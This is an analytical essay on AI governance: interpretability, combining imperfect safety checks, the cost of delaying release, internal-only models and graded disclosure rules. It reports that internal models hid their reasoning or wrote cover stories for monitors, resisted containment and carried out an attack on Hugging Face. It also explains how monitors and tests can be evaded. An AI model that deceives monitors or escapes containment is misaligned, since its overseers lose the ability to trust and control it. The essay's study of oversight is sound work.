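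Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, the company reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. Anthropic didn't say what share of problems these methods detect, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to its goal. It also retired the roadmap's alignment goal in its current form, acknowledging that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately flawed models less extensively than it had intended.

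Anthropic could measure its progress by extending its earlier experiment with a planted objective. One team could plant 50 different faults in copies of a model, and auditors who hadn't been told what the faults were could look for them. If the auditors found 45, the detection rate would be 90 per cent. But this rate would cover only faults that someone had thought to plant, which may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

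### Nanda's case for several imperfect checks

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that looking inside a model will ever give people the certainty they want. He used to accept the simple argument that developers have to look there because a deceptive AI can tell them whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal workings would be much harder.

In 2025 he argued that this holds the two approaches to different standards. Behavioural tests have deep flaws, but so does interpretability, because models mix many concepts in the same neurons and the best tools make errors. He also thinks it is generally hard to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and expects that neither approach will meet it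 for AI far more intelligent than people unless there is a breakthrough.

Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect checks. Developers can have another model read the chain of thought, or edit the chain of thought so that the model being tested believes it isn't in a test. They can also question many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, and create situations where the model could misbehave, apparently unobserved. Interpretability would add a different kind of evidence.

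A simple calculation shows why the difference in kind matters. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. A second behavioural test with the same miss rate may add almost nothing, because a model that sees through one will probably see through the other. If an interpretability check also misses 20 per cent, but independently of the first test, the chance that both miss a dangerous model is

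$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%.$$

That is a large improvement from a mediocre tool, but it is still forty times Nanda's 0.1 per cent. Doing better than his standard would take five such checks even if their failures were independent, which is unlikely in practice.

Amodei could accept much of this. His essay acknowledged that interpretability was not the only way to reduce risk, and Nanda notes that the essay didn't call it the only reliable path. They disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability can become. Nanda is least confident in his forecast for a scenario in which large numbers of AI systems take over the research, which is more realistic now than in 2025.

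Monitoring the chain of thought, which Nanda thought was probably an easier way to make progress than interpretability, has also become a weaker check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for human monitors. If this is common, evidence from inside a model is worth more than Nanda assumed.

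Someone who agrees with Russell could accept everything Nanda says and still conclude that developers shouldn't release these models, because a developer can't show that the risk is small if no combination of checks is reliable. Nanda recognizes that with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, people can decide not to build it, rely on less powerful AI to find better safety methods, or deploy it and take the chance. His argument is a serious objection to requiring full understanding before release, since developers might never achieve it, but it doesn't establish that releasing a poorly understood model is acceptable.

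### What waiting would cost

In his September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even if he is far too optimistic, people could die if a very capable model is kept out of use.

Waiting is worth it, roughly, if

$$\Delta p \times H > B,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the wait reduces the chance of a disaster, $H$ is the harm the disaster would do, and $B$ is the benefit lost in the meantime. If a year's wait cuts the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it saves 50,000 lives on average. That would justify withholding a model that could save 20,000 lives in the year, but not one that could save 200,000.

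Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, but the formula is still useful because it shows that a wait is justified only if it reduces the risk. If researchers learn nothing during the year and nobody adds safeguards, the risk will be the same when the model comes out.

Holding back a poorly understood model may let competitors get ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that policymakers may have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind.

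Two common objections to holding a model back are that the public loses its benefits and that less patient competitors will release theirs anyway. The second objection partly weakens the first. If a rival releases an equally capable model three months later, holding the first model back delays the benefits, and protects the public, for only three months. The lasting harm is to the company, which loses customers, and to everyone else if the rival is less careful. A law that binds all the companies in a country would solve much of this problem within that country.

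Holding back poorly understood models wouldn't solve the problem of competition with China, on which Amodei and his critics disagree. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead. He thinks that making the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

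The United States could wait a few months to understand these models well enough without losing its lead. But in 2025 Amodei estimated that a reliable check-up was five to ten years away, which is much longer than a lead of 6 to 12 months. On those figures, waiting for understanding would require an agreement with China. Amodei could reply that other safeguards will make AI safe enough sooner, but then release would no longer depend on understanding.

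Some benefits don't require a general release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone can read the proof, even though very few people can use the model. A company could similarly give hospitals or laboratories a model's results without giving them the model. This would help scientists more than the millions of people who want an assistant for ordinary work.

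### Models that never go on sale

A rule about release does not cover models that companies keep for internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, reporting for Axios in November 2026, that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

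These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the report doesn't show how widespread the doubts are. But the employees know far more about the unreleased models than outsiders do, and many would presumably gain financially from a successful release. Their doubts are a good reason for a regulator to ask for the test results.

One idea under discussion is to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only inside the companies. Anthropic has already done this with one model, which its August risk report described as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On one index of general ability, the model was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that its lead was larger in the work Anthropic wanted it for.

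Keeping a model inside a company prevents most misuse by outsiders, but the model itself may still do harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and computing power, and may help build its successor.

A ban on release could make matters worse, because a company that can't sell its best model has more reason to use it for its own research, where outside researchers can't look for flaws. A description requirement for frontier models should therefore apply from the first serious internal use, as testing would under Amodei's November proposals. Companies could provide much of the required information. Anthropic, for example, aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development work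 and to use AI to search them for problems, including sabotage by its own models.

### Grading the requirement

No developer can fully describe a frontier model's reasoning, so a strict description requirement would ban all frontier models. A graded requirement could distinguish between uses of the same model. For example, a software company might use a model as a coding assistant, with a programmer reading each suggested change before accepting it, or as an agent that works on the company's servers for three days with internet access, unchecked until it finishes.

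One option is to require a fuller description as autonomy or the stakes rise. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) supports the related idea that governments should be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in important social roles until adequate protections exist. For the coding assistant, the company could describe what the model can read, how it did in tests and how often programmers accept its suggestions unchanged. Explaining how the model reasons matters less, because programmers can judge the code themselves. But if they accept nearly every suggestion within seconds, the assistant is almost unsupervised, and the company should have to provide the fuller description.

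For the three-day agent, the company would need complete logs, a tested list of everything the agent can reach, and evidence of how it behaves when it has no sign that it is being monitored. The company could provide the logs and the list, but its evidence about behavior would be incomplete. If the top grade also required a full account of the agent's reasoning, no frontier model could pass. A graded rule would therefore have to leave out that requirement or prohibit some uses.

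The Federation of American Scientists suggests a gentler form of grading for government purchases. Agencies would place AI systems on a "gradient of interpretability" and count poor understanding against a system when comparing them. This avoids a ban, and it might be enough for a coding assistant. But it needs a ranking of how well people understand each system, which the Federation admits is hard to define at present. For the three-day agent, all the suitable models may be poorly understood, so agencies would favour the best understood of them, which could still be unsafe.

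A second option is to describe limits on what the model will do, without explaining how it works. Russell's list of unacceptable behaviours is an example. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) calls such limits "behavioural red lines" and applies them to what people do with AI and what AI does by itself. The company can strictly limit the coding assistant by letting it write only in the programmer's editor. That limit holds whatever happens inside the model, although a programmer could still accept code with a dangerous flaw.

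The agent needs wide access to do its job, so its limits depend much more on its own behaviour. If it takes 5,000 actions in three days, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing a red line, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{5000}\approx 5\%.$$

A company might want the chance that its AI agent fails during a three-day run to be below 1 in 1,000. To show this by testing alone, it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 25 years of running time. Many copies could run at once, so this is possible, but only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

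Limits are also hard to define. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about red lines for AI that does research by itself. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even a rule like "never break into another computer" becomes unclear when a company asks an AI agent to test the company's security.

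The third option is to require developers to state what they don't know. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The coding assistant's developer might admit that it had hardly tested the assistant in some programming languages and didn't know how often programmers miss security flaws in its suggestions. This disclosure would take little work, and customers could immediately start reviewing the suggested code more carefully.

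For the agent, the developer might have to write, "We assume that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, but we can't confirm this." If the duty only requires disclosure, the developer can publish that sentence and release the agent immediately. But for high-risk systems, *Declare and Justify* would stop development unless the assumptions very probably hold. That condition would make the duty nearly as strict as a description requirement, because nobody can currently be that confident about how an agent behaves outside tests.

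Liability would give the disclosure some force without an automatic ban. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* proposes holding developers responsible for harm that foreseeably results from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour they can't predict. A developer that had admitted not knowing how its agent would behave would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. Developers would therefore have a reason to leave out such admissions, so the law would have to make the statement compulsory and let auditors check it for omissions.

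Compensation is a poor substitute for prevention when the damage is larger than a company can pay, and Russell doubts that liability deters anyone in such cases. He told Bello that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 may have cost the world about $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten, while the firm's contract limited its liability to a refund.

A better rule would require the developer to match each important unknown with a limit that makes it less dangerous. If the developer doesn't know whether its monitoring would catch an agent that hides its actions, the agent could work on a copy of the company's systems, unable to send payments or messages, until a person had reviewed the results. If the developer doesn't know how the agent behaves on very long tasks, someone could check it every few hours. These limits would make an agent that runs for three days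 slower and less useful, but they would hardly affect the coding assistant, and a regulator could relax them as the evidence improved.
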